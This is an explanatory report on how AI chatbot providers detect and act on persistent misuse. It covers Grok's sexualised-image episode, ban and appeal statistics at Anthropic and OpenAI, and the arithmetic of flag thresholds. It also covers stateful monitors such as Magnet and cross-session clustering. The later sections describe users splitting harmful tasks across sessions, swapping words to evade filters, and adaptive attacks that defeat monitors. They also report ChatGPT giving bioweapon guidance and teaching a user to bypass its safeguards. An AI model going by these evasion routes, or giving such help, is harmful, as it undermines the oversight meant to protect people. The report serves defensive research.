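These requests were less concentrated than fiction in WildChat, where the top 2% of fiction users had more than 80% of the conversations. The published totals imply that the top 2% of users here, 17 people, produced between 22% and 36% of the cases. Part of the difference may be that WildChat's heavy users had 13 months to build up their totals, while Grok's had five weeks.

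Sampling also hides some repeat requesters, so their true share is probably higher than 20%. If the researchers collected one conversation in ten, a user with ten cases who appeared in the sample at all would look like a one-time requester about 60% of the time. But each visit to the page collected neighbouring conversations, so it could pick up several requests that one user sent in quick succession, making the heaviest users look somewhat more dominant than they were.

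The study also counts only requests that worked. Someone whom Grok refused 50 times would be among the 839 only if another request had succeeded. The nine may have been unusually persistent, or they may have learned which requests still got through. Fontana and colleagues mention an earlier audit of 43 incidents in which users replaced obvious words to evade the safeguards.

Fontana and colleagues conclude that restrictions on repeat requesters could reduce the problem but not eliminate it. A rough estimate from their figures is that banning every account immediately after its first confirmed case would have prevented 687 of the 1,526 cases, or 45%. Banning accounts after the second case would have prevented 517, or 34%. Both estimates assume that nobody would have come back with a new account. But they may also be too low, because X could have banned many of these users sooner for cases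 from before the study or outside the sample.

### Why the estimates run from 3% to 85%

The January estimates of the share of Grok's images that were sexualised are far higher than 3%. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to examine 525,000 images, one to find women and one to judge whether the image was sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that there were at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images to an estimate of about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

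For *Grok Unleashed*, the first AI Forensics report, Bouchaud (2026) used another AI model to classify the 20,000 images from December. The highest figures come from the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh. She counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over 24 hours in early January, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). TechSpot reports that she put them at 85% of Grok's output.

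| Source | Period | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | at least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised photorealistic images of anyone, swimwear included | 65% |
| Oh, in Bloomberg and TechSpot | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 85% |
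| AI Forensics | 13–14 January | People in minimal attire | below 10% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February–27 March | Conversations with a confirmed request for a sexualised image of a real person, which Grok met | about 3% |

Timing probably explains most of the gap. Oh's figure covers a single day near the height of the episode. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to below 10% by mid-January, more than a month before Fontana and colleagues began collecting data.

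The definitions also differ. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not look at prompts or original photos, so its 65% can include pictures of invented people, pictures people made of themselves, and photos that were already revealing. Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request about a real person, and a human check removed 42% of the conversations their model had flagged. The January figures would have been lower under Fontana and colleagues' definition, but nobody has calculated by how much.

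Sampling probably matters less. The Center for Countering Digital Hate sampled at random from 4.6 million images. Bouchaud collected without a content filter but did not claim a complete record. Fontana and colleagues sampled conversations, which can contain more than one image. They also lost 1,436 conversations whose images were no longer available, perhaps because X or the users had deleted them. Even if all of those had been cases, the share would have been under 6%.

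None of the January percentages shows how many people were responsible. Bouchaud's 20,000 images came from 8,500 users, an average of 2.4 each, but the report does not separate users who asked for sexualised images from those who asked for something else. Conger and colleagues' estimate works out at about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, which is too many for a tiny group. Even if every account involved had made 100 a day, it would have taken 2,000 accounts. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that free use came with daily limits, which restricted how much any one account could contribute.

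### Charging for the feature or blocking its output

A payment limit reduces the number of people who can request images but, unlike an output block, doesn't restrict what they can get. AI Forensics found that users with X's paid verification badge made 22% of Grok's images before 9 January and virtually all of them afterwards. If nobody had subscribed to keep the feature and existing subscribers had made as many images as before, the total would have fallen by 78%. Conger and colleagues say only that it fell significantly.

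On the day the limit began, Belanger (2026) reported in *X’s half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn’t block free image editing* that people could still edit images without paying. Grok's separate app also remained open to non-subscribers.

Charging also does little to stop the most determined users. Someone who asks every day may well subscribe to continue, though someone who has asked once out of curiosity is unlikely to. Even so, casual abuse continued. Fontana and colleagues found 669 users with a single confirmed case in data collected when Grok's account was supposed to make images only for subscribers. Many of these users presumably already subscribed for other reasons.

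Payment may be more useful for enforcing bans, provided the company issues any. Fortune (2026) notes that subscribers have card details on file and are, in theory, easier to identify. CIR argues that billing information makes it much harder to hold several accounts or return after a ban, but adds that X also accepts cryptocurrency.

The output block probably did more to change what Grok produced, but the two measures came too close together to separate their effects cleanly. AI Forensics measured the fall to below 10% on 13 and 14 January, after the payment limit and around the time the block was announced. The payment limit alone could explain the fall only if, before the limit, fewer than 10% of subscribers' images had shown people in minimal attire, compared with about 65% of other users' images. It is more likely that X had already begun to tighten Grok's safeguards, as AI Forensics suggests.

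The block also worked against first-time requesters, whom a ban can stop only after they have done harm. But Conger and colleagues found that although Grok largely ignored requests for the most common kind of revealing clothing, it still produced slightly less revealing versions. The roughly 3% that Fontana and colleagues found weeks later also got past the block. Their study has no comparable data from before the restrictions, so it can't show how much either measure reduced abuse.

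Neither restriction covered Grok's own website at first. Euronews (2026) reports that AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations on 19 January and found that an overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. This shows that people could still get sexualised images there, but not how many had moved from X. Users don't have to post their requests publicly on the website, so outsiders can't count them by account as they can on X.

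## Warnings and bans at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside researchers have to use network addresses, similar wording or public account names to infer who sent each request. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, run the accounts themselves, so they can track one user's activity over months and then warn, restrict or ban that user. Both companies publish the steps they take, but neither seems to publish how many violations lead to each one.

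### From a flag to a ban

Both companies treat jailbreaking as a violation in itself. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits bypassing Claude's guardrails without permission, including by jailbreaking. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* lists attempts to bypass safety filters among the common reasons for a warning. Anthropic also forbids sexually explicit content, and OpenAI can close an account for nudity or sexual content. Many of WildChat's heaviest fiction users would therefore have risked a ban on Claude or ChatGPT even without a jailbreak.

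Enforcement usually begins with a flag, an automatic mark on a conversation or account that may have broken the rules. Anthropic runs several classifiers at once during a conversation, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Each is a version of Claude set up to recognise one type of violation. OpenAI also uses classifiers, along with blocklists and software that compares files with known illegal ones.

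A flag doesn't prove that the user did anything wrong, and Anthropic says a blocked reply doesn't either. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that the company's trained reviewers look at the flagged material together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, pass it on for closer review or decide that the user broke the rules.

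| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | For prompts that Anthropic believes break its rules | For certain violations, including attempts to get round safety filters |
| Restriction | Slower, limited or suspended access | Limited access, or a block on sharing content |
| Ban | Grounds include repeated violations, an unsupported location and breaches of the terms of service | Grounds include repeated violations despite warnings, breaches of the terms and failed identity checks |
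| Appeal | A form that users reach by logging in to the banned account | A link in the notification email, or an online form |

Users don't always go through these steps in order. OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately once it finds an offence that merits a ban. It also considers how serious the violation was and whether the user has committed others, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). Anthropic reserves the right to act even when it only suspects a violation. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' policies, found that Anthropic added warnings to its list of possible measures in the version that took effect on 12 November 2026.

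### Ending a conversation without closing the account

Claude can also end a conversation itself. According to brainai-pro.pages.dev's *Anthropic’s Claude can now end ‘persistently harmful or abusive’ conversations* (2025), it does so as a last resort after repeated refusals. But the user can start a new conversation straight away or edit an earlier message.

Ending a conversation stops someone from wearing Claude down within it, but does little to stop a user who starts a new one. It could even help them, since resent WildChat story prompts that had been refused succeeded more often in a new conversation than in the old one. An account-level defence would have to record that Claude ended the conversation and count it against the user. Anthropic's published descriptions don't make clear whether the company does this.

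In October 2026, Anthropic announced a rule against sustained, needless cruelty towards its models. CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026) reports that the rule covers only extreme, repeated cases with no discernible purpose. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) adds that ordinary frustration and research on the models are exempt. *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (Sood, 2026) describes ending the conversation as the main way of enforcing the rule and notes that Anthropic doesn't explicitly mention bans. But the rule is part of the *Usage Policy*, and Anthropic can suspend or ban users for any violation of that policy.

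### 11.4 million banned accounts in six months

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans each half-year. The figures first appeared in *Platform Security* (2025) and then in three editions of *System Trust and Reporting*, from August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
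| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, but that doesn't show that jailbreaking increased. The total includes accounts banned for breaching the terms of service or for using Claude from a country where it isn't available, and the Usage Policy also covers spam, stolen payment cards and automated sign-ups. Anthropic does not break the bans down by reason, so jailbreakers could have held most of the 11.4 million banned accounts or a tiny fraction of them.

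The figures may not be fully comparable over time either. The first two editions mention only violations of the *Usage Policy*, while the last two also mention the terms of service and the region rules. Anthropic may have widened the count or only described it more fully. The change in wording can't explain the jump in 2026, though, because the last two editions both use the broader description.

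The closest thing to a breakdown is a separate count of reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material. Anthropic made 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, and 12,614 of them came from matching files against known images. Because the count is of reports rather than accounts, and uploading a known image requires no jailbreak, it is of little use for estimating how many users were trying to get round Claude's refusals.

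Ban totals don't show whether a few users account for most jailbreak attempts either. Someone who is banned, returns on nine new accounts and loses them all adds ten to the total, while a company that shares one account adds one. The totals also leave out users who only got a warning and jailbreakers whom the classifiers missed. Above all, Anthropic doesn't publish how many violations each banned account had committed, so outsiders can't calculate what share came from the accounts with the most violations.

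OpenAI doesn't seem to publish a comparable total. Its threat reports count networks of accounts, with more than 40 between February 2024 and October 2025 (Nimmo, 2025). These include scams and covert influence operations, and each can contain any number of accounts.

### How many bans were mistakes

Anthropic's appeal figures give a rough idea of how often it bans the wrong people. It reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, about 0.4% of those it issued. If the people who didn't appeal had been wrongly banned as often as those who did, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistakes.

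The true number is probably in between, because people who did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal. But Anthropic may have rejected some valid appeals, and it may have reversed some justified bans to give users a second chance. Even users whose appeals succeed lose access while they wait, and Anthropic warns on its appeals page that replies are taking longer than usual.

The success rate of appeals more than tripled in 2026. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it may have become more generous with appeals. There was about one appeal for every 29 bans, almost the same ratio as in the previous half-year. If most of the extra bans had hit accounts that their owners didn't mind losing, appeals would probably not have kept pace with bans. This is weak evidence because people who run many accounts can also submit many appeals.

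### Counting flags before acting

Classifiers make mistakes, so a company that banned users after a single flag would ban many harmless people. One solution is to wait until an account has several flags. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations and correctly flags half of the conversations that contain a harmful request, and that flags are independent.

If each conversation has a 1% chance of being flagged, a harmless user with 100 conversations has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, chance of at least one flag. The chance of exactly k flags in n conversations is C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where p is the chance of a flag in each conversation and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n. The chance of five or more flags is 1 minus the sum of the chances of zero to four flags.

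| User | Chance of a flag per conversation | At least one flag | Five or more flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmless conversations | 1% | 63% | 0.3% |
| 20 harmful conversations | 50% | almost 100% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 harmless conversations | 1% | almost 100% | 97% |

The first two rows show the benefit of counting flags. Raising the threshold from one flag to five protects nearly all the harmless users in the first row and still catches nearly all the persistent users in the second. It also protects privacy, because reviewers don't have to read the conversations of everyone who gets one false alarm.

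When harmless users far outnumber harmful ones, they can make up most of the accounts that reach five flags, even if only 0.3% of them do. Among a million harmless users with 100 conversations each, about 3,400 would reach five flags. Among 1,000 harmful users with 20 harmful conversations each, about 994 would. More than three-quarters of the accounts that reached five flags would then belong to harmless users, which is a good reason for a person to check the conversations before anyone loses an account.

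The company could also raise the threshold to eight flags. Only about eight of the million harmless users would then reach it, but 13% of the harmful users would not. That may be acceptable if the violations are erotic stories, but not if they are attempts to build a weapon.

### Harmless heavy users

A fixed count fails because heavy use alone would eventually lead to a ban, as the third row shows. A harmless user with 1,000 conversations has a 97% chance of reaching five flags, nearly as high as the user with 20 harmful conversations. At 100 conversations a month, the harmless user would reach 1,000 in ten months.

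Letting flags expire solves much of this problem. If the count reset every month, the same harmless user would have only about a 3% chance of reaching five flags in any of the ten months. But someone who made two harmful requests a month, each in its own conversation, could never get more than two flags in a month. They could continue for years, even though an account-level defence is supposed to catch such users.

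Another option is to ban users based on the proportion of their conversations that are flagged. A 2% threshold would wrongly ban only about 0.3% of harmless users with 1,000 conversations, but it would catch only about half of the users who hid 20 harmful conversations among 980 harmless ones, because the harmless ones dilute the flags. The proportion is also misleading for new users, since a false alarm in a user's first conversation produces a flag rate of 100%.

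A sensible rule needs a minimum number of flags as well as a rate, and should give more weight to serious violations. A rule that only counts flags would treat ten for explicit fiction the same as ten for requests to make explosives. OpenAI says it considers both severity and repetition, but it doesn't publish how it weighs them against each other.

False alarms are also concentrated among particular people. A crime novelist may spend months asking how a character could poison someone, and a security researcher may study malicious code every day. Their conversations repeatedly resemble harmful ones, so the calculation shouldn't treat false alarms as independent events.

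Suppose that 10,000 of the million harmless users are novelists, researchers and others who do work of this kind, and that they get false alarms in 10% of their conversations. The other 990,000 get slightly fewer false alarms than before, so the overall rate is still 1%. If each user has 100 conversations, about 12,000 harmless users would reach five flags, rather than 3,400. Roughly 81% of them would come from the small group, which makes up only 1% of harmless users. Raising the threshold would help this group much less than other users, because its members would average ten flags each.

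Anthropic has programs that adjust safeguards for approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. They should reduce false alarms for eligible researchers, but a novelist has no obvious way to qualify for either. It's easier to verify that someone works in a laboratory than to verify that a long series of questions about poison is for a book.

### One account with many people behind it

A shared account can look like one very heavy user. If 50 employees share an account and each has 100 harmless conversations, the account would get about 50 false alarms at the same 1% rate. If one employee also had 20 harmful conversations, the expected number of alarms would rise to 60. The company would struggle to notice the extra ten, and banning the account would cut off 49 people who had done nothing wrong.

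The same problem affects developers who use an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to a model. An app may have thousands of customers whose requests can all reach Anthropic through the developer's single account. Anthropic bases its warnings on thresholds for violations across the whole API account, so a developer can get a warning because of what customers typed. This makes sense if the developer can find the customers responsible and block them. But the threshold would have to adjust for traffic, or every large developer would eventually cross it.

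Anthropic can also put an organisation on hold for unusual activity even if a member's own account is in good standing, and the member can then ask for a review. OpenAI lists inappropriate sharing of accounts or API keys as a reason for deactivation, which should make it easier to treat one account as one user. It may also temporarily suspend an account that somebody seems to have broken into, because the new activity may not be the owner's.

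Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its rules brought in 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). Like the ban totals, this estimate doesn't measure jailbreaks. But it does mean that stricter enforcement costs revenue, and that a company may be tempted to be more patient with a large customer than with someone on a free account.

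### People who ask once for something grave

Counting flags can't catch someone who makes a single extremely dangerous request. If that request gets one flag, the user stays below a threshold of five, and the rest of the account may be ordinary.

In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT for help with biological weapons and poisons since the previous summer. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* says that some got step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees said even high-school biology students could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) raises the question of whether OpenAI should also have told the police.

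ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so a few hundred people are roughly one in a million. They would barely affect the top share or the Gini coefficient for harmful requests, even if each had asked several times. The summaries of the Journal's report don't give the number of requests per person, so it's unclear whether any were persistent heavy users. Some may have been students, novelists or health researchers. The Decoder reports that OpenAI executives told staff the models shouldn't refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers.

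Suspending an account can stop further questions, but the user keeps any answers already received, so for the most dangerous subjects a company also needs a prompt-level defence that blocks the reply before the user sees it. Anthropic has real-time safeguards of this kind in some areas.

Banning everyone at the first flag wouldn't work well either, because most flags could be false. Suppose a million users hold 100 conversations each, and 100 of these 100 million conversations contain a grave request. A classifier that caught 90% of those requests and wrongly flagged only one harmless conversation in 10,000 would produce 90 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. Since waiting for a second flag isn't safe, a company can block the reply immediately and have someone review the account soon afterwards. This is slower and more expensive than an automatic ban but much fairer.

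### A second account before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

A ban closes an account, but the person may come back on another. CP24 (2026) reports that on 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier.

The most direct description comes from a letter to Canada's AI minister by OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, O'Leary (2026). She wrote that an automated system had detected the shooter's account and human reviewers then examined it. OpenAI shut it down in June 2025 for violating the usage policy but did not tell the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI discovered the shooter's second account only after her name became public.

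The letter doesn't describe the violation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) says the systems that found the account look for misuse, including possible furthering of violence. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that one lawsuit alleges the systems flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". Bond also reports that, according to OpenAI, the shooter created the second account after the ban and kept talking to ChatGPT.

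OpenAI already had a system for finding banned users who tried to return, but it failed in this case. O'Leary promised to improve it and to concentrate on the highest-risk offenders. Anthropic also forbids banned users to return on a new or existing account. It forbids others to give them access too, but these rules can't stop someone the company doesn't recognise.

A banned user's return matters a great deal if the flag count restarts at zero on the new account. Suppose a company flags half of all harmful conversations and bans users at the fifth flag. A user will have ten harmful conversations on average before losing the first account, and ten more on each new one. If the company recognised the user and banned each new account at its first flag, the average for each new account would fall to two. The company would have to link the new account to the old one, ideally before the user sent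 anything harmful.

None of these sources gives the number of violent conversations on either account, so it's unclear whether the shooter was a persistent heavy user or whether a count of flags would have singled her out. In September, Vennavally-Rao (2026) reported in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* that, according to a journalist who had revealed some of the conversations, ChatGPT had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards. It's also unclear whether finding the second account sooner would have prevented the shooting, because another ban would have stopped her from using ChatGPT but would not have alerted anyone who could intervene.

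### When to tell the police

Since the shooting, the dispute has mainly been about the decision not to call the police. Victims' families sued in April, and people who were at the school filed 30 more complaints in September. Bond reports that the plaintiffs claim OpenAI's investigators wanted to alert the police and the company's public-relations side overruled them. OpenAI denies that public relations or the executive named in the complaints had any part in the decision.

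OpenAI has since changed its criteria. Reviewers no longer need to see a target, a method and a time before they refer a case, because a user may be dangerous without telling a chatbot these details. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would have reported the June 2025 account.

The looser standard will probably catch more dangerous people, but also more people writing fiction, venting anger or describing thoughts they will never act on. For them, a mistaken report to the police could be far worse than a mistaken ban. It's also harder to reverse, because an appeal to OpenAI can't undo a police visit.

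Every improvement to an account-level defence also reduces privacy. A reviewer has to read more than the flagged message to tell a novelist from someone planning an attack, and the company has to keep records for several months to notice a pattern over that period. OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access to user information and work in secure systems under confidentiality rules. These protections make leaks and snooping less likely, but a stranger may still read the private conversations of someone who did nothing wrong.

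In March 2026, Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year and decide again whether to refer it to the police, according to Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. Such a review could find dangerous users whom the old criteria had missed, but it would also mean rereading the conversations of everyone whom reviewers had already cleared.

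## Monitors that follow misuse across sessions and accounts

Counting flags on an account works only if individual conversations set off a classifier. A user can avoid setting it off by splitting a forbidden task into parts that each look harmless and requesting them in separate sessions. A session is one conversation, or one run of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, describe a real case in which attackers used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against thirty targets. Anthropic later recognised the operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

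Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much this kind of splitting helps an attacker. They tried two harmful tasks on nine models in 1,080 runs and counted a run as successful if it produced at least half of what the task required. The success rate was 18.7% when the whole task came in one message, 26% when it was spread over one conversation and 37.4% when it was spread over separate sessions. Splitting made little difference for some models.

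### What a stateful monitor has to remember

An ordinary detector classifies each message using only that message, so its output is C(xₜ). A stateful monitor also uses a stored record of earlier traffic, S, so its output is C(xₜ, Sₜ₋₁). It then updates the record to Sₜ = U(Sₜ₋₁, xₜ). This notation comes from Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*. In the simplest case, S is the number of flags on each account.

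Researchers first built such monitors for image recognition. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) describes a design that stores a user's last k queries and raises an alarm when a new query is too similar to them on average. This works for images because few people other than attackers send many nearly identical ones. But ordinary chatbot users often send similar requests, as Sabolić and colleagues point out. A text monitor therefore also has to determine whether a group of similar messages is harmful.

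Storing more data doesn't always help a monitor. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) gave the same Claude model three views of 26 invented attacks and 28 harmless histories, each spread over many sessions. A second version of the attacks was harder to detect because most of the suspicious sessions were worded more innocently.

| What the model read | Attacks caught | Harder attacks caught | False alarms |
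|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 12 of 28 |
| The full history | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 28 |
| A ranked store of 50 entries | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 28 |

The full histories fitted easily into the model's memory, so the most likely explanation for the poor results with them is that harmless material made the evidence harder to spot. But the test was small. Of the harder attacks, seven were caught only with the ranked store and one only with the full history. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time.

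### Magnet and the components a user has collected

Magnet keeps a record of what each user has obtained from the chatbot. Experts break an attack into the components it requires. For phishing, which tricks people into revealing their passwords, these might include a form that collects passwords and an email template. After each session, a language model reads the chatbot's replies, but not the user's messages, and marks each component as present (1) or absent (0). Isak and Dressman chose the replies because users can lie about the purpose of a request more easily than they can disguise what the chatbot produced.

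Magnet then combines the sessions. A component counts as present in the user's record if it appeared in at least one of them.

| | Component A | Component B | Component C | Component D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Session 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Session 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| User's record | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This invented user has two of the four components, so Magnet would flag the user if the provider had set the threshold at half, but not at three-quarters.

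Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 cases. The harmless cases seem to have come from WildChat and from failed attack runs. Precision (P) is the share of flagged cases that really were attacks. F1 combines precision with the share of attacks caught (R) as 2PR / (P + R).

| Detector | Attacks caught | Precision | F1 | False alarms among harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
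| Each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0% | 1.8% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8% | 4.2% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | 95.5% | 84.0% | 3.6% |

Magnet's precision and the false alarm rates are calculated from the published figures, which exactly fit an even split of 168 attacks and 168 harmless cases. On that basis, Magnet caught 126 attacks and wrongly flagged six harmless cases. It caught only five more attacks than the detector that kept 20 messages, a difference that could easily be chance. Magnet was less affected when the researchers padded the histories to confuse the detectors. With the most padding, the share of attacks it caught fell from 73% to 66%, while the other detector's share fell from 59% to 43%.

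Magnet doesn't measure persistence. A user who obtained a component once has the same record as one who obtained it 500 times. Magnet stores nothing when the chatbot refuses, so a WildChat user who kept resending a refused prompt would have an empty record. Magnet could supplement a count of flags but couldn't replace it.

This kind of monitor could also wrongly flag harmless heavy users, because the record only ever grows. Suppose an attack has five components, three of them are enough for a flag, and the model wrongly marks each one as present in one session out of 1,000. If these errors are independent, a harmless user has a 0.7% chance of being flagged after 100 sessions and a 74% chance after 1,000. Isak and Dressman added harmless sessions to attack histories and found that the results changed little. This tested whether harmless material hides an attack, but they didn't test whether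 a long harmless history eventually gets flagged.

Magnet is also limited by its list of components, because it can find only attacks that an expert has already described. The researchers tested it on just two kinds of attack and assumed that each attacker used a single account. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar assumption for an earlier set of per-user monitors, but acknowledges that attackers may switch accounts.

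### Grouping similar activity from different accounts

The online monitor that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built doesn't need to know which accounts belong to the same person. It looks for similar activity across all of them, in four steps:

1. A language model gives each new request, together with the conversation so far, a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. Software converts the text into numbers that represent its meaning and adds it to the group with the closest average. If no group is close enough, it starts a new one.
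3. Each group keeps its most suspicious excerpts, from any account, with their scores and session numbers. It drops duplicates.
4. If the request has a high score, or the group's scores have built up past a threshold, a language model reads the request alongside the group's most suspicious excerpts and decides whether to refuse it.

For example, a provider might refuse any single request that scores at least 0.9 and review a group when its four highest scores add up to at least 2. Four requests that each score 0.55, sent from four accounts in the group, would not be refused, but their total of 2.2 would trigger a review. Under the review instructions, matching steps in different sessions count as stronger evidence than repetition within one session.

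The researchers hid 50 split-up hacking tasks among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations. They repeated the test five times with new harmless conversations and compared the results with those of a monitor that saw one session at a time.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One session at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
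| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One session at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | One session at a time | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The stateful monitor was clearly better, but it still interrupted many harmless conversations. One example in the paper has 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones. A false alarm rate of 4.30% would interrupt about 1,170 of the harmless ones, or more than four for every harmful conversation in the data.

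An attack also counted as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it, even if the attacker had already made a lot of progress. With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, attackers took about 25 harmful steps before being caught when detection was slowest, compared with 37 under the other monitor.

The extra delay was negligible for about 99% of requests, because few of them reached the review in step 4. Grouping also reduces the number of comparisons. If a million past conversations form 10,000 groups, the software compares each new request with 10,000 averages instead of a million conversations. The stored data grew in proportion to the number of groups.

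Brown and colleagues then had six people who knew exactly how the monitor worked attack it for two months. They made more than 100,000 attempts. To the researchers' surprise, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variations of the same text on different accounts. Many jailbreaks in WildChat were exact copies, which should be even easier to group. The testers also found that ambiguous excerpts could stay in a group too long and cause false alarms, so the researchers changed the design to reduce this.

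The monitor is much weaker against people who design their attacks around it. Sabolić and colleagues tested a version of it against two programs that keep adjusting a jailbreak until it works. It cut their success rates from 77% to 0% and from 80% to 9%, but attacks adapted to the monitor succeeded up to 100% of the time. In this version, a group stays blocked once the model has classified it as harmful, so a harmless user who later asks something similar also gets a refusal.

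### Near-copies of refused prompts

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler signal: many near-copies of requests that the chatbot has already refused. It also suggests watching for sudden changes in what a user wants, for instance from general information to sensitive data. It is a position paper that tests neither signal and sets no thresholds.

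Near-copies of refused prompts are a better sign of persistence than near-copies in general, because most people who repeated a story prompt in WildChat were getting answers. But a count of refused near-copies could still mislead. Someone who requests the same innocent scene 1,000 times would get about 19 refusals at the 1.9% rate that Deshmukh and colleagues found for non-explicit stories. Someone who sends 25 versions of a forbidden request and gets 20 refusals has almost as many. The two users differ in the share of their near-copies refused, which is 1.9% for the first and 80% for the second. Both measures would still wrongly flag a user whose harmless request the chatbot mistakenly refuses every time.

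This check would need little computation, since the software only has to compare a prompt with the same user's earlier refused prompts. Zhang and colleagues recommend running lightweight checks first and using a language model only for high-risk or ambiguous cases. The online monitor saves most of its time in a similar way.

### Why the results are hard to compare

A monitor's score depends heavily on the kind of misuse it is tested on. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) ran 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 artificial records of agents at work. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one set-up scored 0.96 at recognising harmful tasks that had been split up, but only 0.52 when the harmful instruction came from outside material, such as an email the agent had read.

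The results depend just as much on how success is measured. With false alarms limited to 10%, most set-ups caught 78–96% of the split-up tasks. But the first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task in only 14–50% of cases. Most of the other first flags came too early, before the agent had done anything harmful.

Pramod and colleagues don't use F1, because it depends on how common misuse is in the test data. The *Magnet* results show how large this effect can be. In the table, each detector's detection and false alarm rates stay fixed, and only the share of users who are attackers changes.

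| Share of users who are attackers | F1, Magnet | F1, each session separately |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the test | 84% | 61% |
| 1% | 28% | 28% |
| 0.1% | 4.0% | 4.6% |

Magnet's lead disappears when one user in 100 is an attacker, and it falls behind at one in 1,000. The false alarm rates are based on only six and three cases, so the reversal is uncertain. But at one attacker in 1,000 users, only about 2% of the users Magnet flagged would be attackers, so an F1 of 84% is clearly weak evidence of how it would perform on a real service, where attackers are rare.

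The studies also count different things. Magnet wrongly flags 3.6% of harmless cases, each representing one user's whole history, while the online monitor wrongly refuses a request in 1.47% of harmless conversations. A user with 100 harmless conversations would have a 77% chance of at least one wrongful refusal if the errors were independent. The online monitor could therefore affect far more people despite its lower rate, although one refused request is much less serious than a flag on an account.

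Even the benchmark can't show which of the two designs is better, because each of its records covers a single session. On most models, the set-ups that judged the agent's actions flagged 28–48% of the records in which the agent refused as soon as harm was about to begin. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms because no harm followed, but a refused attempt is useful evidence for a provider looking for persistent users.

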